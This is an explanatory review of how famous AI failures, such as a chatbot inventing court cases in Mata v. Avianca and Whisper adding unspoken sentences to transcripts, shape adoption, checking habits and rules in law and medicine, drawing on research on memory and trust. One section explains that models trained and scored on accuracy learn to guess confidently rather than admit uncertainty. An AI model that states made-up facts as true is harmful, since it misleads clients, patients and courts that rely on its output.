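# How single, widely reported AI failures affect the use of AI in law, journalism and medicine

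## The question and what would answer it

Lawyers, journalists and doctors use AI systems to search, summarise, draft and transcribe. These systems sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, and a few of these errors have become famous. Psychological research on memory and trust, surveys of AI use in the professions, and tests of how often AI systems go wrong all bear on how a famous error affects the people who hear of it.

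In March 2023 a lawyer in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had invented. "I just never thought it could be made up," the lawyer who had done the research told federal judge Castel in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). That same spring, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran recorded interviews through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper transcribed the sentence and then added several that nobody had spoken, including a claim that the boy "killed a number of people". By 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a transcription tool built on Whisper, according to Burke and Schellmann (2024) in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*.

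How should each of these failures change what a professional does? A lawyer who reads about the brief can protect a client by looking up every citation, which takes minutes and gives a definite answer. A doctor who reads about the umbrella has a harder job, because the invented sentences sit among accurate ones and can be checked only against the doctor's memory of the conversation or the recording, if the clinic has kept it. Neither reader learns how often the error occurs. One instance refutes the belief that such an error cannot happen, which the New York lawyer held, but it is almost useless for deciding whether the error happens once in ten uses or once in ten thousand. The sensible amount of checking depends on that frequency, on the damage one error does and on how much work the checking takes.

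### Failures, statistics and hallucinations

A high-salience failure is a single AI error that is concrete, easily retold and widely reported. Most errors do not qualify. For example, Koenecke and colleagues recorded a case in which an AI added "Thank you for watching!" to a retelling of Cinderella, an error that hardly anyone would repeat to others.

An aggregate accuracy statistic is an error or success rate measured over many outputs of an AI system. In the Whisper study, for example, 187 of 13,140 audio segments, or 1.4%, were transcribed with invented text. This rate depends on the inputs and on the unit being counted. More than half of the audio came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and their long pauses made inventions more likely. The segments averaged ten seconds, so a fifteen-minute conversation would contain about ninety of them. If each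 segment independently had a 1.4% chance of containing an invention, the conversation would have about a 72% chance of containing at least one. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

A hallucination is AI output that states something made up as if it were fact. It can be a false claim invented for a legal brief or words in a transcript that aren't in the recording. The term doesn't cover ordinary errors, such as when a speaker in the Whisper study said "pick the bread" and the system wrote "take the bread". The system then hallucinated a line of recipe that no one had said.

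Language models state these falsehoods fluently because of how developers train and score them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Spelling and grammar recur so often there that the model reproduces them almost without error. An obscure person's birthday may appear once or never and can't be inferred from other birthdays, yet a date is still the most likely continuation of "was born on". Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a model's hallucination rate on a given kind of fact is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.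 Later training reduces such errors, but developers usually compare models by accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likens this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may earn points but a blank never does. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, but over three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters also encourage guessing, since they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

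A legal citation is close to a worst case on this account. Its form is so regular that a model gets it right, but the existence of a particular case is a one-off fact. Researchers disagree about how far better training can fix the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs with evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Even on the hopeful view, errors only become rarer, so a heavily used system will still make some.

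### Three outcomes

People who ask whether a scandal changed anything may mean any of three outcomes. Adoption is the share of a profession that reports using AI. Verification practice is what a professional does to check AI output before relying on it. Institutional rules are the orders, policies and training requirements that courts, employers and professional bodies adopt. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) makes a related distinction between an organisation's decision to buy a tool, an individual's choice to consult it, and that individual's readiness to replace a first judgement with the tool's output.

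A failure can change how people check AI output and the rules for using it while adoption keeps rising. In the New York ruling, Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool" and sanctioned the lawyers for submitting invented cases and then standing by them. A lawyer could have followed the ruling by looking up every case while using ChatGPT more than before. Adoption did rise in both law and medicine. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas lawyers using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of physicians with at least one use of AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026, though the latest questionnaire listed more uses.

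Rules also don't always lead lawyers to check AI output. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented cases keep reaching courts despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), a review of industry surveys, describes many law firms that adopted AI tools quickly and are still working out policies and training.

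Opinion is a poor substitute for any of the three. Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) recorded a sharp rise in lawyers' weekly use of AI and a drop in their enthusiasm for it. In the previous year's survey, 73% of the law-firm lawyers who used AI most often held a positive view of it; in 2026, 44% of frequent users at firms saw both pros and cons. One of the two legal experts whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed said that lawyers had grown so cautious that it was "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. This is only one person's account, and such shame might reduce use or might only make lawyers less willing to admit to it in a survey.

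For any of these outcomes, a change counts as lasting if it is still visible a year or more after the failure, when coverage has faded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 75 reported incidents involving self-driving vehicles, treats the bursts of media attention after events such as fatal crashes as short-lived. The one-year threshold excludes brief reactions, such as a firm banning chatbots for a week or everyone double-checking everything for a month. Rules meet it easily because they stay in place until somebody repeals them, whether or not anyone obeys them, but verification is harder to sustain because a professional has to decide to check each new document.

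### The missing comparison

Comparing AI adoption in a profession before and after a scandal cannot isolate the scandal's effect, because over the same months models improved, prices fell and employers pressed their staff to use the tools. Law firms were also responding to competition, which Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) names as the main force behind their adoption of AI.

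Research on software development illustrates how background trends can bias an estimate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The estimated gain from starting to use AI shrank once the analysis accounted for monthly changes common to all the developers. Estimated output was then about 1.2 to 1.4 times its earlier level, depending on the method. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulated 5,000 software teams, where the true effect is known because the computer can run each team again without AI. A plain before-and-after comparison overstated AI's effect on the rate of faulty software changes by 9%, because it attributed to AI a rise in defects that was happening anyway. That error is tolerable, but the bias grows with the background trend, and AI adoption in the professions has risen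 very steeply.

The usual remedy is to compare against a group that the event did not affect. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada its built-in AI tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) could therefore subtract the change in Australia from the change in the early countries over the same weeks, which removes any trend the countries share. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A famous AI failure leaves no similar comparison group. News of the New York brief reached lawyers everywhere at about the same time, and it reached doctors and journalists too. Comparing lawyers who had heard of the case with lawyers who had not would hardly help, because people who follow AI news are probably more likely to use AI anyway.

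The period before the scandal was also very short. ChatGPT had been public for about six months when the New York court held its sanctions hearing in June 2023. The two Texas surveys date from 2024 and 2026, so neither covers that period.

The simple comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose that 20% of a profession uses AI when a scandal breaks, and that the scandal makes some of the others put off using it.

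| Share of the profession using AI | At the scandal | 1 year later | 2 years later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had there been no scandal | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| With the scandal | 20% | 30% | 45% | 73% |
| Effect of the scandal, in percentage points | 0 | −10 | −15 | −2 |

At the two-year mark, the scandal was keeping 15 in every 100 members from using AI. Its effect was therefore lasting by the definition above, although the latecomers had almost caught up by the fourth year. Surveys can record only the middle row, where adoption more than doubles in two years, so a reader of those surveys would conclude that the scandal had little effect.

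The same middle row is equally consistent with other histories. If adoption would have reached 45% after two years without the scandal, the scandal had no effect. If it would have reached only 35%, the scandal raised adoption by ten points, perhaps because people learned from the coverage that the tool existed. The observed rise is the sum of the background trend and the scandal's effect, so without an independent estimate of the trend, we can't tell even whether the scandal raised or lowered adoption.

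### Experiments and cases

Experimenters can create the comparison group that real incidents lack by randomly choosing which participants hear about an AI error. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is then caused by hearing about the error. Researchers at Boston University did something close to this with warnings, in a study described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (2026). They told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about the summaries checked its output significantly more often on that task. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, where checking stayed rare. So a warning can change how often people check a tool's output without making them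 give up the tool, and it can do so for one task but not another. It is uncertain how far this applies to a law office, because the students had no client or licence to lose and a researcher's caution is milder than a public humiliation.

Cases from working life involve real penalties and years of follow-up, but nobody controlled what else was going on. They are most informative about rules, because a court or an employer that issues a rule can name the event that prompted it, and a stated reason is evidence of cause even without a comparison group. They are less informative about verification, which happens in private and mostly comes to light when it fails. A count of failures does not measure verification because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, such counts mix the underlying frequency of harm with the amount of use and people's readiness to notice and report. For adoption, cases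 alone can establish little more than whether use is rising or falling, so any argument about whether a failure slowed it has to rely on experimental findings about memory and trust.

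## Why a story is remembered longer than a statistic

A lawyer may read about an invented citation and a tool's error rate in the same week, and only later decide whether to trust the tool, based on what they still remember. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%. The paper calls this difference the story-statistic gap.

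### The product-review experiment

In a study described in a 2022 discussion paper, Graeber and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online survey platform. For each of three invented products, such as a restaurant, participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so without further information the right answer was 50%.

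Each participant then read a statistic about one product, for instance that 4 out of 13 randomly drawn reviews were positive. For another product, the participant read a story that gave the verdict of one randomly drawn review and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, a customer named Justin gets stale fish, sushi rolls that fall apart and a rude waiter. The remaining product was a control, with no extra information. The study randomly assigned which product came with a statistic, a story or nothing.

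Participants answered immediately and again a day later. The first answer reflected all differences between stories and statistics that are unrelated to memory, such as a reader's suspicion that other customers met the same waiter. Participants received no new information overnight, so any later change came from memory. They knew about the second round, and one in ten could win $30. Their chance of winning fell with the square of their error. For example, an answer of 70% gave a 91% chance if the review was positive and a 51% chance if it was negative. The final sample of 985 participants excluded people who admitted to writing the information down or whose beliefs moved the wrong way after a statistic.

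At first, the statistic moved beliefs by an average of 20.6 percentage points in the direction of the evidence, and the story moved them by 18.3. A day later, the statistic's effect had fallen to 5.6 points and the story's to 12.3. Both initial shifts were close to what probability theory prescribes for the ratings alone, so participants hadn't overreacted to the story when they read it.

These averages combine people who remembered the information with people who didn't. When participants wrote down what they could recall, 61% got both the type of information and its direction right for the story, but only 27% did for the statistic, and only 7% could reproduce its exact numbers. Those who couldn't recall the type and direction had gone back to about 50% on average, while those who could had kept nearly all of their initial shift. The statistic's initial effect was 20.6 points, and 27% of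 that is about 5.5 points, almost exactly the effect that remained. So the 73% fade happened mostly because about three in four people forgot the statistic altogether.

### When the order reverses

Suppose a lawyer reads a reassuring test result and a news story about an invented citation. The story raises the lawyer's estimate of the chance that an AI-drafted brief contains an invented citation, and the test result lowers it. If the two effects add together and fade at the rates in the experiment, the lawyer's later estimate depends on how much they differ in size at the start.

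| Change in the estimate, in percentage points | Story | Statistic | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, at once | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| First example, a day later | +6.8 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Second example, at once | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| Second example, a day later | +6.8 | −8.1 | −1.3 |

In the first example, reading both items initially makes the lawyer trust the tool more, but a day later the lawyer trusts it slightly less than before reading either. In the second, the statistic's initial effect is large enough that it still outweighs the story's a day later. A story with a smaller initial effect will overtake the statistic within a day unless the statistic's initial effect is more than about 2.5 times as large (0.68 divided by 0.27). In the experiment, it was only 1.1 times as large.

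If the same rates held for another day, the story would have the larger effect in the second example too, at 4.6 points compared with 2.2 for the statistic. This is a guess, because Graeber and colleagues measured beliefs only twice. Adding the two effects together is also an assumption, because their participants never received both a story and a statistic about the same product.

### Cues and competing memories

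Graeber and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which a question works as a cue. Everything a participant reads leaves a memory trace made up of features. A statistic's trace holds little beyond the product's name, the setting and a rough sense of whether the numbers were good or bad. A story's trace also holds the sushi, the waiter and Justin's annoyance. A day later, the question about the restaurant activates similar traces along with the right one, and they compete, which psychologists call interference. Someone who retrieves the wrong trace, say the figures for a bicycle, recognises that it doesn't apply and falls back on 50%.

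In the basic model, the chance that the cue brings back the right trace is

1 / (1 + the summed similarity of that trace to every other trace),

where similarity runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Take two competing traces, each with a similarity of 0.6 to a statistic but only 0.05 to a story. These numbers are invented, but statistics do tend to resemble one another more than stories do. The chance of recall is then 1/2.2, or 45%, for the statistic and 1/1.1, or 91%, for the story. With five competing traces it drops to 25% for the statistic and only to 80% for the story.

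The researchers tested this prediction on 1,018 people by varying the number of products. With a single product, the gap in beliefs was close to zero. With three products and then six, participants recalled the statistics far less often, while their recall of the stories changed little.

Stories lose their advantage when they resemble each other. In another experiment, participants read a favourable story about a bar and unfavourable ones about a restaurant and a café. When the unfavourable stories were about food and service, the bar story still moved beliefs by 4.4 points after a day. When all three stories were about interior design, it moved them by 1.3 points. Reports of lawyers citing invented cases are also very similar, so readers probably confuse them. But confusion weakened the bar story's effect because the other stories were unfavourable. A lawyer who mixes up two reports of sanctioned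 briefs still remembers that chatbots invent cases, because both reports describe it.

If distinctive detail protects a memory, adding some to a statistic should help. Graeber and colleagues asked some participants to imagine a typical review behind the information they had received and to write it down. The prompt gave them no new information and hardly changed their immediate answers. A day later, the information moved their beliefs by 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 for people without the prompt, and correct recall was 43% rather than 33%. These figures combine people who had seen a statistic with people who had seen only the verdict of one review. The gain is much too small to close the gap in the main experiment.

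In 2022 the economists attributed the gap in recall between stories and statistics mainly to interference. The published version of their paper gives a larger role to the resemblance between a story's content and the prompt, which makes the story easier to recall.

*The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994) found the opposite pattern. Each respondent read one message, either a story or statistics, written in a vivid or plain style. Both kinds of statistical message still had an effect after 48 hours, and the effect of the vivid one lasted a week. Neither kind of story had a detectable effect at either delay. Respondents who read a single message had little to confuse it with, and Graeber and colleagues also found almost no gap between stories and statistics under that condition. This could explain why the stories had no advantage in 1994, but not why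 the statistics did better. The gap seems to depend on how much similar information people have to keep apart, and anyone following AI news has a great deal of it.

### Stories that survive a correction

Forgetting is only one reason a story can gain influence relative to other information. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested how much influence a story keeps when people learn immediately that it is irrelevant. Their 1,500 participants judged four invented companies, again starting from 50%. For each company, they saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leadership. Participants knew there was an even chance that the verdict concerned a different company. They gave an estimate, learned whether the verdict applied, and then gave a second estimate.

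When the verdict didn't apply, the correct final answer was 50%. Participants who had seen only the verdict were still off by an average of 1.3 points in the verdict's direction, and those who had read the story were off by 4.2 points. The difference persisted when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, and even when they learned before reading the story that it was irrelevant. The difference was no longer detectable when a neutral description of the company's offices and products replaced the persuasive paragraph.

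Musolff and colleagues suggest that a glowing account shifts the reader's starting point by bringing other good companies to mind. After the correction, the reader discards the verdict but can't restore the old starting point. Many participants who admitted that the story had influenced them failed to undo its influence. In a follow-up with 1,000 people, participants were more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict alone, though the estimates were less accurate.

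The study doesn't test whether aggregate figures are easier to correct than stories, because its "statistic" was one analyst's opinion. The effect that remains after the correction is also small. The closest parallel in professional life is a lawyer who learns that a notorious failure involved a different product, or a version the developer has since replaced. The lawyer may accept this completely and still trust the tool a little less.

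### The availability heuristic

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a mental shortcut they called the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The shortcut often works because common events are usually easy to recall. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage, makes an event memorable.

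The story-statistic gap differs from the availability heuristic. In the model of Graeber and colleagues, people reason correctly from what they recall but go wrong because they have forgotten the statistic. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily they recall it. A lawyer asked about AI errors can recall the New York brief but no error rate, and then take the ease of finding an example as a sign that such errors are common. The corrected-stories experiment is closer to the heuristic, since what came to mind influenced people who had forgotten nothing.

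Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, looked for the heuristic among 7,370 physicians at American veterans' hospitals, using 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath. Shortness of breath can be a sign of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and physicians tested for it in 9% of the visits. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed a case, that physician's testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 15%. Physicians didn't order more of two unrelated tests, so they had not simply become more cautious about everything.

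Ly found no statistically significant change in any ten-day period over the following fifty days. The effect may still have continued, because testing across the whole sixty days after a diagnosis was 0.87 points higher than in the sixty days before, and a rise confined to the first ten days would average only about 0.2. Ly also could not tell whether the extra tests were wasteful or made up for earlier neglect. The same doubt applies to a lawyer who checks more citations after a scandal, since many lawyers may have been checking too few.

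### From product reviews to professional work

Participants in the product experiment were right to learn from a single review, because the researchers had drawn it at random. Reporters choose which AI failures to cover by how striking they are, so a famous failure is much weaker evidence of how often a tool errs. If professionals remember it as well as participants remembered Justin's dinner, their estimates of the tool's error rate will be less accurate than any estimate in the experiment.

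In other respects the experiment probably overstates the statistic's disadvantage. Graeber and colleagues excluded people who took notes, but a hospital choosing transcription software can look up the error rate when it decides, so the figure has no time to fade from memory. In a summary of their findings republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the economists conclude that statistics work best shortly before people act. But according to *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, a single case still influences people who see it beside the summary figures.

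One day is also a very short time compared with a year, during which professionals keep encountering reminders and new evidence. Ethics courses retell the story of the New York brief, vendors repeat their accuracy figures, and a lawyer who uses AI every day sees it succeed and fail. Swire-Thompson (2022) cites an experiment in which reminders of a correction made people's beliefs more accurate. Whether the story or the statistic has more influence after a year may therefore depend more on which one colleagues and employers keep repeating than on how fast either fades without reminders.

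Harm from not using a tool may never become a story about the tool. Choudhry, Anderson and Laupacis, writing in the *BMJ*, studied doctors treating patients with an irregular heartbeat. The blood thinner warfarin prevents strokes in these patients but can cause bleeding. After one of their patients bled while taking warfarin, doctors had about 21% lower odds of prescribing it to later patients, though the estimate was imprecise. Harm that might have come from withholding the drug had no detectable effect on their prescribing. Professionals may respond to AI similarly, because people can easily blame a chatbot for an invented citation but are unlikely to blame a missed precedent on the decision not to use one.

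## How far people generalise from one AI error

Lawyers are more likely to remember the New York brief than an error rate, but they still have to decide how far to generalise from it. Their firm may offer them a newer version of ChatGPT, a rival company's research tool, or a program that summarises contracts. Researchers have separately studied how an error affects trust in the system that made it, in other AI systems, and in AI used for other tasks.

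### Trust in the system that erred

Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested it in five studies. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also forecast each applicant's rank.

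The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw how the model did on 15 applicants, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

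The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In one study the human alternative was another participant, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. People who expected a nearly perfect model can reasonably think less of it after seeing its ordinary errors, but that doesn't justify switching to a forecaster who has just done worse.

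*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) describes the results of later research as mixed. Logg and colleagues found that people sometimes follow an algorithm's forecast more closely than a person's, though experts in the field do so less. A 2020 literature review by Jussupow and colleagues links aversion to poor performance by the algorithm, little human involvement and expertise in the user. Experiments by Berger and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm improve relied on it more. So people don't dislike algorithms in general, and their reaction to an error depends partly on whether they think the algorithm can learn from it.

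*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Lawyers and doctors who edit an AI draft have far more control, so they may be less ready to abandon a tool than the 2015 experiments suggest. Participants in those experiments also saw a series of numerical forecasts, which is very different from reading about one spectacular failure.

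### Trust in other AI systems

Most people who hear about a famous AI failure weren't using the system that failed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested how far such news affects what people expect of other systems, in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. The studies found that people generalise one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than they generalise one person's failure to another person, an effect the paper calls algorithmic transference.

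One study adapted a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state recalculated her needs and cut her care to 32 hours without explanation. Half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky was to miscalculate, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

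The average rating was 5.32 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.84 for the Kentucky official. The gap is 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the human group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Both averages were above the middle of the scale. Every participant read about a failure, so the study can't show how much either article changed people's expectations. Some of the gap could come from participants' existing suspicion of algorithms.

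Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. Social psychologists have found that people see more variety within their own group than in other groups, and participants regarded algorithms as outsiders. In a study with 502 participants, the average similarity rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people doing the same job. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. That analysis is correlational, but two further experiments varied how the systems were described.

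| What participants read about | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits, with nothing about how alike the systems are | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, after learning that the states' systems have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, where the new algorithm decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, where the new algorithm assists a person who decides | 4.30 | 4.60 |

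The gap was no longer detectable when participants learned that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common. If participants had been suspicious of algorithms in general, this information should not have removed the gap, so the result is good evidence for the proposed cause. It is weaker evidence for a practical remedy, because participants read something close to an instruction not to generalise. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision, although the algorithm that had failed in the news had worked alone.

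Technical knowledge made little difference. The effect was about the same size in a sample of 202 people with training or jobs in computing, and scores on a 16-question test about AI didn't predict who generalised more. People who were uncomfortable with new technology generalised more.

In another experiment, participants read about the same failure, attributed to an algorithm, a person or a brand. They more strongly expected another algorithm to fail (an average rating of 5.14) than another brand (4.21). So a report that "AI" invented a court case may damage trust in other AI products more than a report that blames a named company.

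Longoni and colleagues consider the generalisation largely unwarranted for government algorithms, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. Generalising is easier to defend for language models. The transcription tool that thousands of clinicians use is built on Whisper, so false text in Whisper's output is direct evidence about the tool. And if hallucinations come from how developers generally train and score language models, an invented citation from one chatbot is a reason to check the citations of another.

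### Trust in AI on other tasks

People also generalise from one task to another, partly according to how hard each task is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They start from a sensible way to judge people. Suppose a strong mathematics student fails 2% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% and 80%. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. An observer who initially thought the two students equally likely should be 91% sure of facing the weak one after a failure on an easy problem, and 67% sure after a failure on a hard one.

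The reasoning goes wrong if a different set of problems is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that people perceive as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI,

where λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores human difficulty, to 1, for someone who relies on it completely.

To test this, they collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on the easy ones. Current models would solve nearly all of them, but the experiment only needed a system whose errors didn't follow the human pattern. Participants predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and revised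 their prediction. A separate group did the same for a randomly chosen person.

Before seeing any results, participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. When ChatGPT failed a problem, they lowered their predictions more if the problem was easy for humans. By the paper's estimates, failing a problem that 10% of people get wrong lowered predictions for ChatGPT by about 5 points more than failing one that 80% get wrong. When a person failed, the difference was about 11 points. It was also about 11 points when ChatGPT succeeded, with success on the harder problem raising predictions more. Participants treated failures on easy problems as a sign of general incompetence in an AI, but no more strongly than in a person.

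Projection can therefore produce too much trust as well as too little. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to an AI or a human and then saw the result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but in an earlier, larger sample, participants in the black-box condition were also less likely to use the AI for everything.

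The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that the site's staff have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful exchanges from the site's records and then two failures. One group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make and the other saw stranger ones, although other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey explained where in the car to install one in the first group's version and recommended a brand of baby food in the second's.

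The stranger errors reduced trust by 75% more than the more reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable errors. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot, Dewey. That difference is statistically significant, but the percentages represent about 6 and 15 people.

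The inference was mistaken in Dewey's case. Dewey picks answers by scoring textual similarity, and its score differs from a human sense of what is similar. An absurd mismatch is therefore little more evidence of poor overall quality than an understandable one, and users found most of Dewey's answers very useful. In other settings, people may be right to expect AI to struggle with what humans find hard. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that difficulty affects both in similar ways when they reason about content moderation dilemmas.

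An invented citation falls between these cases. It is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's unaided recall of other obscure facts, such as dates or quotations, because the same weakness produces errors in all of them. It is much weaker evidence of how well the chatbot can shorten a contract that a lawyer has pasted in.

### When a human expert uses the AI

Clients and patients usually see AI output only after a professional has handled it. Two experiments in 2026 examined whom people trust in that situation, though in both the human made the mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student planning a course schedule with an adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book,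 asked an AI to check, or received an automatic warning from one. The final schedule was always valid.

The mistake lowered participants' trust in the adviser on every measure and made them less willing to use the adviser again. Their trust in the AI didn't change significantly, even though they had watched it catch the mistake. A second study by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots, with either two mistakes or none. In a combined analysis of this study and the advising study (323 participants in total), mistakes again lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, while ratings of the AI and of the human-AI team didn't change significantly.

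Kim and colleagues did not directly compare the fall in trust in the human with the change in trust in the AI, so they don't claim that one was larger. Participants were online volunteers imagining themselves as students or patients, and nobody asked them who was responsible for the mistake. Because the AI was always right, the studies don't contradict algorithmic transference, which concerns what people infer when an AI fails.

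These results don't show how people react when an AI invents a case and a lawyer fails to catch it. It is plausible that much of the lost trust would be trust in the lawyer, because people marked down the human expert even when the final result was correct. But an experiment would have to include AI errors to show whether the lawyer's involvement protects the AI's reputation.

### Whether trust recovers

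Leffrang and colleagues tracked people's trust in an adviser over ten rounds, starting with a costly error. Participants managed flood defences and forecast a river's level, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In each round, they made a forecast, saw the advice and could revise. Both advisers gave identical forecasts. The first was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good. On average, people advised by the algorithm moved their forecasts 40% of the way towards the advice, compared with 31% for those advised by the expert.

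The researchers had expected the bad forecast to hurt the algorithm more than the expert, but they detected no such difference. Over the following rounds, participants increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. With only 87 participants, the study could have missed a moderate drop straight after the error. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods beside every forecast, so they never had to judge it by a single failure. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which trust fell sharply after a conspicuous error and later corrections partly restored that trust.

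Recovery of this kind requires people to keep using the system. A lawyer who drops a chatbot after reading about the New York brief never sees the good answers that might restore confidence. In Dreyfuss and Raux's formal model, likewise, rejecting AI entirely can always persist, because someone who never uses it gets no evidence against their low opinion of it. News of a failure might therefore have its most lasting effect on people who had not yet tried the tool, while regular users recover quickly.

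None of these experiments showed working doctors, lawyers or journalists an AI making a mistake in their own field. The participants were mostly laboratory volunteers, online workers and parents, and even the computing professionals were judging a benefits system. People in these three fields might react more strongly, since the literature links expertise to greater aversion, or less strongly, since they can often check the output themselves. Their employers may also decide which tools they use. These studies are therefore a poor guide to how many lawyers a scandal would put off using AI.

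### Which failures should spread furthest

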